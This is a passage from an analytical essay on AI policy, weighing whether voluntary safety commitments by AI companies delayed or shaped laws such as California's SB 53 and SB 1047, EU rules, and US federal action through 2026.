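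Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company can only break a promise that is definite, a cautious lawyer will change "will" to "aim to", or advise publishing nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can face penalties for ignoring it, but they can still word it vaguely. The EU's code leaves signatories less room for vague wording because it specifies what a framework has to contain.

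### Whether law would have come sooner

Nobody can observe what legislators would have done if companies had promised nothing, and the order of events is consistent with more than one explanation. Companies began publishing principles in 2016, the EU proposed a law in 2021, companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023, and California made the frameworks compulsory in 2025. Without the frameworks, California might have acted earlier because the lack of safeguards was more obvious, or later because it had nothing to build on. It might also have passed a stricter law that worked badly.

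The 2023 White House commitments clearly didn't satisfy California's legislators, who passed SB 1047 the following year. The governor vetoed the bill because he was concerned about the burden on developers. Companies obtained the veto by opposing the bill openly, which they could have done without adopting any voluntary principles.

At the federal level, voluntary commitments look more like a substitute for law. Two presidents from different parties have accepted them from AI companies, and Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety. The accord can't have caused Trump's opposition to regulation, which came first, but it gave his administration something to offer instead of new rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered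 onerous, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. Earlier that year congressional leaders had considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason for the lack of a law. He said that consensus was elusive and that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" a congressional task force's proposals. Companies had long cited the pace of AI as a reason to make their principles provisional, and Johnson used the same reason to explain why Congress had set no rules.

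People who have decided the fate of particular bills could provide better evidence. A committee chair's notes might show that members dropped an audit requirement because the companies had already promised audits, or that the promise convinced them audits were practical enough to require. The same accord could have either effect on different members. Its signatories agreed to hire auditors before the end of 2026, which at least makes one comparison possible. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due about a month after that deadline, 120 days after Trump announced the group, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the auditors are in place and the report still finds no reason to make audits compulsory, the line about codifying them will seem less likely to reflect a plan.
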